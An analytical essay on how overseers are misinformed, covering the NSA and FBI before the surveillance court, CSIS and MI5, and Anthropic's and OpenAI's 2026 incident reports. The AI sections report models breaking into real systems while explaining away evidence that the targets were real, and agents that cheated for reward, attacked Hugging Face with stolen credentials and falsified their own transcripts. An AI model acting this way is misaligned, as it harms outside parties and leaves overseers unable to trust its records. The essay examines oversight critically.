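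The other 90 per cent or so of the transactions held single messages. Some of these could also be purely domestic, because a message between two people in the United States may travel through another country on the way. But the reviewers had stopped examining a transaction once they saw that it held only one message. After Bates raised the problem, the NSA looked again but still gave him no estimate. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common among the single messages than among the bundles. Bates used this to work out an upper figure:

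- Ten of 5,081 bundles is 0.197 per cent.
- Ninety per cent of 13.25 million transactions is 11,925,000 single messages.
- Applying 0.197 per cent to these gives about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year.

The larger figure therefore came from an assurance rather than a count. The smaller one is also uncertain, because the NSA could not classify 224 bundles in the sample. If one in twenty of those had contained a domestic message, the estimate for bundles would have more than doubled. The NSA asked Bates to presume that none did. He accepted that the number was probably small but would not assume it was zero.

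He concluded that the NSA was probably collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, along with tens of thousands of other messages involving constitutionally protected people with little or no connection to a target. He wrote that the disclosure "fundamentally alters" the court's understanding of what it had been approving.

Bates also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation regarding the scope of a major collection program". The first concerned the phone records. The second concerned a programme, approved in 2004, that collected data about Americans' internet communications in bulk. The court had limited the kinds of data the NSA could collect, but almost every record included data the court had not authorised. Wheeler noted that, after an earlier violation, the NSA had carried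 out about 25 spot checks on that programme between 2004 and 2009 without reporting the problem.

Lawfare observed that Bates gave the government credit for disclosing the 2011 error but still called it a misrepresentation. Bates (2012) used this harsh word again in *Memorandum Opinion*, but it does not establish whether anyone meant to mislead him, because a person can misrepresent something by honest mistake. Less is publicly known about how this error arose than about the alert list.

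### Anthropic's two corrections

Anthropic corrected two of its public accounts in 2026. The first was its explanation of why Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In July the company attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes its judgement that they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic explained in its July post, excerpted in Willison (2026), that Claude had treated the real systems it reached as part of the simulation it had been told about, and had picked one company because its name happened to match a fictional name in the test.

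At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration, but said the company was analysing the incidents in depth. Anthropic published the results on 9 September and identified two recurring faults in Claude's behaviour. These were "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

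The company did not withdraw the first explanation entirely. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traced all four incidents to the same misconfiguration. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it carried on despite considerable evidence that they were real. If the test set-up was the whole problem, Anthropic could solve it by closing the connection, but a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence could appear in any task that other users give the model.

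Anthropic had the transcripts of three of the four incidents in July, so the revision came mostly from reading them more carefully. In one run, the model stopped when it recognised that the target was real, which should have prompted doubts sooner. If one model could work that out, a false instruction did not fully explain the others' mistaken belief. In the July post, Anthropic seems to have accepted what the models wrote about their situation as the reason for what they did.

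The other correction concerns safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from the company's models as very low. A second risk report, published in August, changed the February rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The February report had not considered the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback for training it.

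Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the contractor platforms. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors and not by Anthropic, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

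Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything people had typed on the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The finding is reassuring if the model flagged the right transcripts, since staff read only 92.

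But a few contractors on the same platforms did abuse their access in another way, by exploiting a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, which was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic confirmed the abuse after an outside tip in April. It also concluded from the filter gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Walton had said something similar about the NSA after learning of the alert list.

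### Why nobody noticed the difference

In each of these cases, the people who ran the system and the people who described it had different ideas of what it did. NSA engineers built a two-part list that the agency's lawyers described as having only one part. The Section 702 procedures and the court's approvals concerned "communications", but the equipment on the cables collected transactions and generally could not distinguish those containing one message from those containing many. Wheeler similarly argues that, in upstream collection, the legal categories begin to break down once an agency selects internet traffic by the packet. Anthropic's February report assessed a set of safeguards without considering a large group of users whose traffic bypassed them.

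The overseer sees only the written description of a system and bases its approval on that. When Bates reviewed the court's earlier decisions on Section 702, he found that they had depended on what the government said it was collecting. The court had carefully examined safeguards for a programme that collected separate messages, but the NSA was running a different one. More careful judges might not have noticed, because the documents in front of them were consistent.

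Internal reviewers often start from the same description, so they can audit a system for years without finding the part that the description leaves out. The NSA's lawyers, inspector general and compliance office all reviewed the phone-records programme, but Alexander explained that they generally concentrated on how analysts searched the stored database. They believed this was where the rules applied, so they had little reason to examine an automatic comparison that happened earlier. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters had a similar effect, because it also disabled the records a reviewer would have checked.

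Repetition makes the error harder to find. The first report about the alert list got a good deal of attention in August 2006, and staff then reused its description for more than two years. A paragraph that the court has accepted several times does not seem to need checking, and new staff might reasonably assume that somebody had verified it.

To correct the first report, someone needed to follow one phone number through the system, from when it went on the alert list to when an analyst saw a result, and compare each step with the report's text. The Justice Department's lawyers did something close to this in January 2009, when they asked the people who ran the list how it worked. Asking the report's author to be more honest would not have corrected it, since the author had explicitly asked for corrections.

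### Whether the vagueness suited the agency

A less charitable explanation is that the NSA benefited from the vague wording and did not want to clarify it. The alert list, designed to reveal contacts between foreign terrorism suspects and people in the United States, was valuable to the agency, and applying the standard properly would have removed almost nine-tenths of the numbers on it.

The government's own evidence gives this explanation some support. In an order of 28 January, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who in the executive branch had known that the alert list contained unapproved numbers, and when each person had learned it. In reply, Alexander listed eleven NSA staff who knew or might have known before the January briefing, most of them since May 2006. Five were on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports, including two lawyers. He cautioned that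 people on the distribution list had not necessarily read the reports.

The inspector general's office had also come close to preventing the problem. In April 2006 it suggested that the court's order should spell out how the alert process worked, but the agency did not take up the suggestion and so missed a clear chance to put the question to the court. Later that year, the part of the NSA that ran the list indicated to the inspector general in internal correspondence that the numbers on it were approved. Whoever gave that assurance may have confused the two lists, the same mistake that appears in the reports.

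The evidence against deliberate concealment is stronger, at least for the alert list. Staff had described the process in written procedures and sent them to the agency's lawyers, which people trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. The lawyer who wrote the false description had asked others to correct it. When outsiders finally asked how the list worked, an NSA representative told them. The wrong totals are also what one would expect if people had mixed up two lists. By late 2008 those totals considerably overstated the alert list's size, which gave the agency no advantage.

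Alexander found no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the court or withheld information from overseers. He had an incentive to say so, because the court was considering whether to hold officials in contempt, and the government's lawyers were arguing that contempt required a wilful violation. Nobody outside the government had questioned the eleven people. Walton did not decide the matter, but he wrote that, whatever their cause, the misrepresentations had kept both the government and the court from correcting daily violations for more than two years.

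If a misunderstanding stops analysts from using data they are entitled to, they will probably complain within days and someone will fix it. A misunderstanding that gives them more data than the court allowed can last for years, because it inconveniences nobody at the agency. The mistakes that last will therefore tend to favour the agency, even if staff make just as many in the other direction. All three of the misrepresentations Bates counted let the NSA collect or search too much, but this is only weak evidence that anyone intended them. It is much better evidence that an agency can't be expected to find such mistakes unless someone prompts it to look.

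The missing estimate in 2011 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. emptywheel stressed that the NSA never estimated how many of the single messages were purely domestic, even after Bates asked. By then everyone knew what the question was. The count would have taken more work and might have produced an embarrassing number. But the agency did not hide that it had no estimate, so Bates was able to respond by calculating his own.

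Anthropic's original accounts were also more favourable to the company than the ones that replaced them. A faulty test set-up worries customers less than a model that reasons badly, and "very low" sounds better than "low". The company replaced both accounts itself, and revised its explanation of the test incidents in less than six weeks. It also had a Claude model review part of the August risk report before publication. According to The Next Web, the review described that section as candid and largely faithful but one part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them without fully addressing them. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but publishing the criticisms let readers see them.

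The correction about the contractors took longer. A misdescription can become concealment if people learn that it is false and knowingly leave it in place. In 2009 the Justice Department corrected the NSA's account six days after its lawyers first had doubts. Anthropic's filters began running on the contractor platforms in April 2026, so the company had presumably found the gap by then, but the risk report that corrected the February rating did not appear until 14 August. Working out a new rating may well have taken months, but adding a note to the February report saying it had overlooked 50,000 users would have taken much less time.

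## Candour when the overseer hears only one side

The lawyer who wrote the first false report about the alert list believed it and asked colleagues to check it. Courts expect more than that from a party that appears without an opponent. Under the duty of candour, the party must give the court all material facts, including unfavourable ones. An agency can breach this duty by leaving out something the judge needed to know, even if it writes nothing false.

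In the main American and British cases, breaches of candour came to light because someone outside the court compared the agency's statements with records the judges had never seen.

### Why silence can be a breach

In an ordinary trial, a lawyer must not lie to the judge but can usually keep quiet about facts that hurt the client, because the other side will look for them. When only one side appears, nobody else will raise them. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct therefore require a lawyer in a one-sided hearing to tell the judge all material facts the lawyer knows, "whether or not the facts are adverse". English courts have a similar rule, called full and frank disclosure.

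Suppose an agency wants to tap a man's phone because he has met a foreign spy three times. If the meetings took place, its application is accurate. But if he reported each one to another branch of the government, the meetings no longer look very suspicious. His lawyer would point this out in an open hearing, but in a secret one the judge can learn it only from the agency that wants the tap.

Canada's Federal Court, which approves warrants for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), has explained what the duty of candour requires of an intelligence agency. The court built on a 2002 Supreme Court of Canada ruling that a party appearing alone owes the judge "utmost good faith" and may not withhold relevant information that harms its case.

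In October 2016 Justice Simon Noël found that CSIS had breached this duty for a decade. The service had used its warrants to collect data about communications, such as who had contacted whom. Since 2006 it had kept some of this data even when it concerned people who posed no threat, and had analysed it at a special centre without telling the court. Noël ruled that CSIS had no legal power to keep the data. He also held that it should have told the court about the programme from the start, since a judge who sets conditions on a warrant needs to know what will happen to the information.

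The court had learned of the programme from a public annual report by the Security Intelligence Review Committee, a watchdog whose staff could read CSIS's files. In 2013, another watchdog's annual report had similarly led Justice Richard Mosley to discover that CSIS had not told him it was asking foreign agencies to help intercept Canadians' communications abroad.

In May 2020 Justice Patrick Gleeson found another breach. CSIS had supported warrant applications with information it had probably obtained illegally, for instance by paying sources in ways that Canada's terrorism-financing laws seemed to forbid, and had not told the judges. Gleeson held that the service should have identified the problem and disclosed it without waiting for a judge to ask, and he blamed institutional failings at both CSIS and the Justice Department.

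His ruling goes further than the American bar rule, which covers only what the lawyer knows. If the duty belongs to the whole institution, an agency can't satisfy it by sending a lawyer who has never heard of the problem. By that standard the NSA would have breached its duty over the alert list even if everyone who signed the reports was honest, because other people at the agency knew how the list worked.

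### The applications to watch Carter Page

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of acting for Russia. He denied it, and prosecutors never charged him.

The surveillance of Page became public and turned into a political fight. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, spent about twenty months investigating it. His staff read more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred people. In *Review of Four FISA Applications*, published in December 2019, he identified seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

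One of the most serious omissions closely resembles the example of the man who met a spy. From 2008 to 2013, Page was an approved contact of another American agency and told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI's application cited contacts with Russian officers as grounds for suspicion, including one he had described to that agency, but did not mention his relationship with the agency. The agency had told the FBI about the relationship two months before the first application. When a Justice Department lawyer asked about it, an FBI agent answered inaccurately.

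The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to investigate Trump for his political opponents. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed the man who had supplied much of Steele's information, and his account cast doubt on important parts of the reports. In the next two applications, the FBI told the court that it had found him "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention that he had contradicted Steele. A judge would naturally have taken this as support for Steele's reports.

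Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had deliberately misled the court, but said he had not received satisfactory explanations. However, before the final application, an FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency to indicate that Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

### The FBI's accuracy check

The FBI already had the Woods procedures, named after the lawyer who drafted them, which were meant to prevent such errors. It adopted them in 2001, after the Justice Department admitted to the court that dozens of terrorism applications contained mistakes. An agent must keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in an application, and a supervisor must confirm that the documents match the claims.

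In the Page case, agents left some claims without adequate support in the file and did not properly recheck old claims when they renewed the surveillance. But even if the file had supported every claim, the check would have missed the worst problems, because it only involves finding a document to support each sentence in the application. A record of Page's contact with a Russian officer would support the sentence about that contact, but nothing in the procedure would lead a supervisor to the separate memo explaining that Page had told another agency about it.

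Horowitz's staff also worked in the opposite direction, reading the FBI's records and asking which facts should have been in the application. Investigators find omissions this way, but the work is very slow, which is one reason they seldom do it.

### Twenty-nine other applications

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. His auditors selected 29 applications to monitor Americans, which eight FBI field offices had prepared between 2014 and 2019. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI could not find the Woods files for four of the applications. In each of the other 25, they found claims that were contradicted or not properly supported by the file. These 25 applications averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

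The Justice Department reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its lawyers and the FBI checked the wider case records and found support for many of the claims. By the time the inspector general published a fuller audit in September 2021, the department had reported 209 errors to the court and considered only four of them material. Many of the rest were slips such as a wrong date, and the department did not think any of the errors undermined the case for surveillance.

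A missing document does not make a claim false, so the department was right to look further before conceding an error. It was also judging the importance of its own mistakes, though, and the sample can't support much confidence about the thousands of other applications. Suppose that one application in ten was so flawed that the court should have refused it. The chance that a random sample of 29 would include none of these is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times:

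0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

So a clean result would still turn up about one time in twenty. The auditors did not choose the 29 at random, which weakens any such inference.

The larger problem is that the auditors compared the applications only with the Woods files and did not look for relevant facts that agents had left out. The department's figure of four material errors therefore mostly measures whether the FBI could support what it had written, but the gravest faults in the Page applications were omissions. Learning how often agents omit a fact like Page's relationship with the other agency would require something like Horowitz's first investigation, repeated for each target.

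The 2021 audit also found that Woods files were missing or incomplete for about 180 of the more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020. The Justice Department reviewed applications for accuracy throughout those years, but it told field offices in advance which ones it would examine, so agents had time to put the files in order.

### MI5 and agent X

In 2022 the British government asked the High Court for an injunction against a planned BBC report about an MI5 informant. The man, known in court as X, was a violent right-wing extremist who had attacked his girlfriend with a machete. MI5 normally neither confirms nor denies that anyone is its agent. A senior officer, identified as Witness A, told the court that MI5 had kept to this policy when it spoke to Daniel De Simone, the BBC journalist working on the story. The judge allowed the BBC to publish but not to name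 X.

MI5 relied on the same claim in two later cases. The woman, known as Beth, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal about MI5's conduct, then went to the High Court to challenge how the tribunal was handling her complaint. The claim mattered because MI5 was using its policy to avoid confirming to her that X had worked for it, which would have been much harder to justify if it had already told a reporter.

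In 2020 an MI5 officer told a reporter, De Simone, that X was an agent, while trying to persuade him not to run a story about X. De Simone kept a record of their contacts. In February 2025 the BBC used that record to show that MI5 had given false evidence to all three courts, and MI5 apologised.

Two inquiries followed, an internal one by MI5 and an external one by Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official. Both attributed the false evidence to mistakes rather than an intention to deceive. In July 2025 three High Court judges, led by the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, found that the inquiries had "serious procedural deficiencies" and that the court could not rely on their conclusions. They also criticised MI5 for supplying its account in pieces as the court pressed for more, which gave the impression that the facts had to be "extracted from, not volunteered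 by" it.

The judges recommended a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose staff have a legal right to MI5's records. They thought it too early to decide whether to bring contempt proceedings against any individual. The main question, whether anyone at MI5 had knowingly misled the courts, remained open.

The BBC could expose the false evidence only because it concerned a conversation with an outsider. If Witness A had been wrong about a discussion between two MI5 officers, De Simone would have had no notes to check the statement against. Page's case was unusual because few surveillance targets become the subject of a national political dispute. The two cases show how a false or incomplete statement can go undetected through several hearings before experienced judges, but they don't show how often agencies mislead courts, because both came to light through luck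 as much as oversight. Four surveillance court judges each approved one of the Page applications, and none had the FBI's files.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Outsiders were able to examine some of the evidence behind OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which is unusual for an AI developer's report on itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

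OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the terms with them. They spent six days on its premises between late July and mid-August and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They could not search the company's systems directly or question the internal model that drove the intrusion. They could ask for more data, which proved very important.

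On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, followed by about 200 more. It also gave them the contents of the agents' message board, so they could check the transcripts against it. They drew a random sample of messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If they had nearly all the transcripts, they should have found one for almost every message.

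The investigators could match only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and matched six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. There is no sign that the company had hidden the rest. It had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion that it already knew about, so the selection reflected its own understanding of what had happened.

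OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and found the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they now had just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

The investigators learned only on this third visit, from the fuller data, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small and easy to spot. They could also see for the first time who had written to whom, which let them reconstruct how hundreds of agents had divided up the work. A report based on the first selection of data could have been entirely accurate and still have missed much of this.

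### Where the two accounts differ

The two reports agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would be scored. By then the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's account also includes this point but gives it less weight.

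The difference over concealment is larger. The investigators devoted a long part of their report to agents' efforts to falsify or delete evidence of what they had done. OpenAI's summary lists four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and taking on other agents' goals. It leaves out concealment, which may be the most important pattern for anyone who has to decide how far to trust transcripts in future.

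The investigation also corrected the public's idea of how big the attack was. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's figure of about 700 attacking agents with the earlier belief that there were one or two. That belief probably came from confusing agents with models, since OpenAI had referred to two models in its July statement, and a single model can run many agents at once.

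On other matters the public still has only the company's account. The agreed scope began on 26 June, so it left out the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff had seen in late May. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards and the way it had handled the investigation. The investigators got one piece of corroboration in conversation, when several researchers told them that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the seven questions the investigators had agreed to answer did not include who at OpenAI knew this and whom those people told, which is probably where an inspector general would have started.

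The two reports are also less independent than they look. OpenAI read the investigators' drafts and drew on their work in its own report, but the investigators did not see its report before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI hired those advisers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the company had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, a worry Horowitz did not have with the FBI. This concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

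The investigation also had a technical weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught this, but they could not rule out that other summaries had misled them.

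### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also gave Congress its original explanation of its test intrusions, in a letter that called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

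In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes a much broader claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It supports this with several separate arguments: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm if they misbehaved.

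Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

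This is a much weaker endorsement than the shared word "low" implies. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably draw the wrong conclusion about next year's models.

METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a list of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But leaving them out still gave the public a more favourable picture than METR had. In a one-sided hearing, a judge would have been entitled to those examples because they were unfavourable.

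The reviewers worked from the internal report alone and did not examine the transcripts, tests or monitoring systems behind it. Their review was therefore closer to a judge's reading of an application than to Horowitz's reading of the files. They could assess whether Anthropic's argument held together, but had little chance of finding something that the internal report also left out. They had less to go on than in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the company also answered more than two dozen questions.

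Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. No regulator had ordered the review. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's governing trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Wider access and heavier redaction

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Akinai's Japanese-language report (2026) on the arrangement said that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something.

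The first results, which appeared on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its August report, the company had said publicly that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

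"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a company might also write it if the figure were 1.3, and most readers would have imagined a figure well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference could matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold in July.

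METR could publish that conclusion but not most of its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the public may share it, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

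| METR's work in 2026 | Who granted access | What METR could examine | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, conversations with staff | Any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| October, misalignment risk | Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
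| November, research speed-up | Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer redacts a document it must publish, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the full version for five years. But the law does not generally require developers to volunteer unfavourable facts, and "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be lawful.

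A stricter duty would be easier to enforce for incidents than for estimates of risk. Investigators can count the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no file contains the probability that Anthropic's models are dangerously misaligned. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in her own name a month after her work at OpenAI, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims is premature, since companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that other researchers can dispute what it means. A judge who doubts an FBI application can at least ask for the file, whereas outside researchers who doubted METR's November assessment would have needed the evidence that Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

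## What the courts ordered and whether the fixes held

A judge who learns that an agency has broken the rules can criticise it, ask for more reports, restrict its use of the data, suspend a programme, press for deletion or act against the people responsible. American and British judges have mostly used the milder measures. In the main cases, no court permanently ended a surveillance programme, although the NSA itself later gave up three kinds of collection that had repeatedly caused violations.

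| Case | What the judges did | How long it took or lasted | What continued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA phone records, 2009 | Required court approval for each search | Six months | Daily collection |
| NSA upstream bundles, 2011 | Ruled the handling rules unlawful and gave 30 days to repair them | Eight weeks from ruling to approval of the repair | Collection |
| NSA prohibited queries, 2016–17 | Postponed the annual approval twice | Six months | Collection under the previous year's approval |
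| FBI applications after the Page case, 2019–20 | Demanded a sworn plan and barred some staff from the work | Until reviews of those staff ended | New applications |
| MI5 data storage, 2023 | Declared past conduct unlawful | Nearly four years after MI5 disclosed the problem | The warrants stayed valid |
| MI5 and agent X, 2025 | Rejected two inquiries and recommended another | Contempt left undecided | MI5's ordinary work |

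### Rebukes and extra reports

In 2015 the surveillance court let the FBI search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes, partly because the government said such searches rarely, if ever, returned anything. To check this, the court told the FBI to report each time its staff read an American's information after such a search. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Approves New Targeting and Minimization Procedures* (Brunner, Kohse and colleagues, 2017) describes the one case the court discussed in its April 2017 opinion, an email in which someone in the United States described child abuse. The court decided that a single case did not undermine its approval and asked the FBI to keep reporting.

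The judges received a number under the requirement but had no way to check it. In emptywheel's *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer’s Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion*, Marcy Wheeler argued that the FBI could not have met the order's purpose under the oversight arrangements of the time. The court later refused to believe a count of zero for a similar type of search.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued a stronger order, *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, eight days after the inspector general's report on Carter Page. In it, Judge Collyer gave the FBI until 10 January 2020 to explain under oath how it would make its applications accurate and complete. She noted that judges must by law decide on the facts the applicant submits, because the agency holds the information and can find more.

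The court then asked David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to assess the FBI's answer. He found its proposed fixes insufficient and recommended more. The FBI introduced forms that prompt agents to look for facts that weaken their case. The Justice Department began "completeness" reviews, in which its lawyers search the FBI's files for important facts that an application left out. The old accuracy check could not find such omissions, so the new reviews were an improvement in design. The court probably helped by setting a deadline, requiring an answer under oath and having someone who knew the system read it.

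### Court approval for each search

Judge Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court went further with the phone records in March 2009. His order let the NSA keep collecting Americans' call records every day but barred its analysts from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission. Technical staff could still open the database, but only to maintain it or to develop and test repairs. To get permission to search for a phone number, the government had to set out the facts behind its suspicion. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first but had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

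Walton also set conditions for considering whether to restore normal access. The NSA had to finish reviewing its whole system, report any further violations and swear that it had tested its technical repairs and that they worked. The FBI's director had to explain the value of the records under oath. The government had cited 275 intelligence reports and three preliminary investigations in nearly three years as evidence of that value. Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant in itself.

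The government thought none of this was necessary, because the NSA had installed a technical block on 20 February. Walton had good reason to doubt it. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records using 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising which database they were in. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst did not install the new version and searched five more unapproved numbers. Even after the NSA had fully introduced the software change and the training, two analysts searched 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009.

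Similarly, the NSA had told another surveillance court judge about filters to prevent over-collection, but in January 2009 it found that the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened the previous July. Walton concluded that he could not accept that the NSA had solved a problem just because it had introduced a technical remedy.

Walton's restriction lasted six months. ODNI's *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* states that the court lifted it in September 2009, after the NSA completed the review, repaired its systems, improved training and added oversight. On 23 September, less than three weeks after the court's new order, the NSA told Walton about more breaches. Analysts had sent search results to colleagues who lacked the training the order required.

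Walton was "deeply troubled" and summoned officials to a hearing five days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*. At the end of October he allowed analysts to share results with other NSA staff who had the right training. These breaches were much less serious than years of unapproved daily searches, but they occurred in the step after the search, where the agency had evidently paid less attention to the rules.

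### Suspended collection and postponed approval

Wheeler recounts on emptywheel that Walton completely halted a supply of foreign call records from July to September 2009 and, later that year, the bulk collection of data about Americans' internet communications. Judge Bates let the internet programme resume on a larger scale in 2010, and the NSA ended it in 2011. By then Bates had allowed the agency to search similar data from its upstream collection, and Wheeler thinks this is one reason the NSA could end the programme.

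In October 2016, after the NSA disclosed how widely its analysts had run prohibited queries, Collyer put pressure on the government by withholding the approval it wanted, rather than by suspending anything. Her first extension ran to 31 January 2017. The government then asked for time until 26 May, and she gave it until 28 April.

On 30 March the government proposed to give up "about" collection, in which the NSA took in messages that merely mentioned a target. The terms that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved in April 2017 were fairly strict:

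- The NSA would lock away most of the raw internet data it had collected upstream up to 17 March and destroy it, which might take a year, with quarterly reports to the court.
- If it later picked up a message that only mentioned a target, it would destroy the message on recognising it and report a violation.
- It could still collect a bundle of messages, but only if the target was a party to all of them.

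In return, Collyer lifted the ban on searching upstream data with Americans' identifiers, the rule that analysts had been breaking. She reasoned that the data would no longer contain the messages that had made such searches so intrusive.

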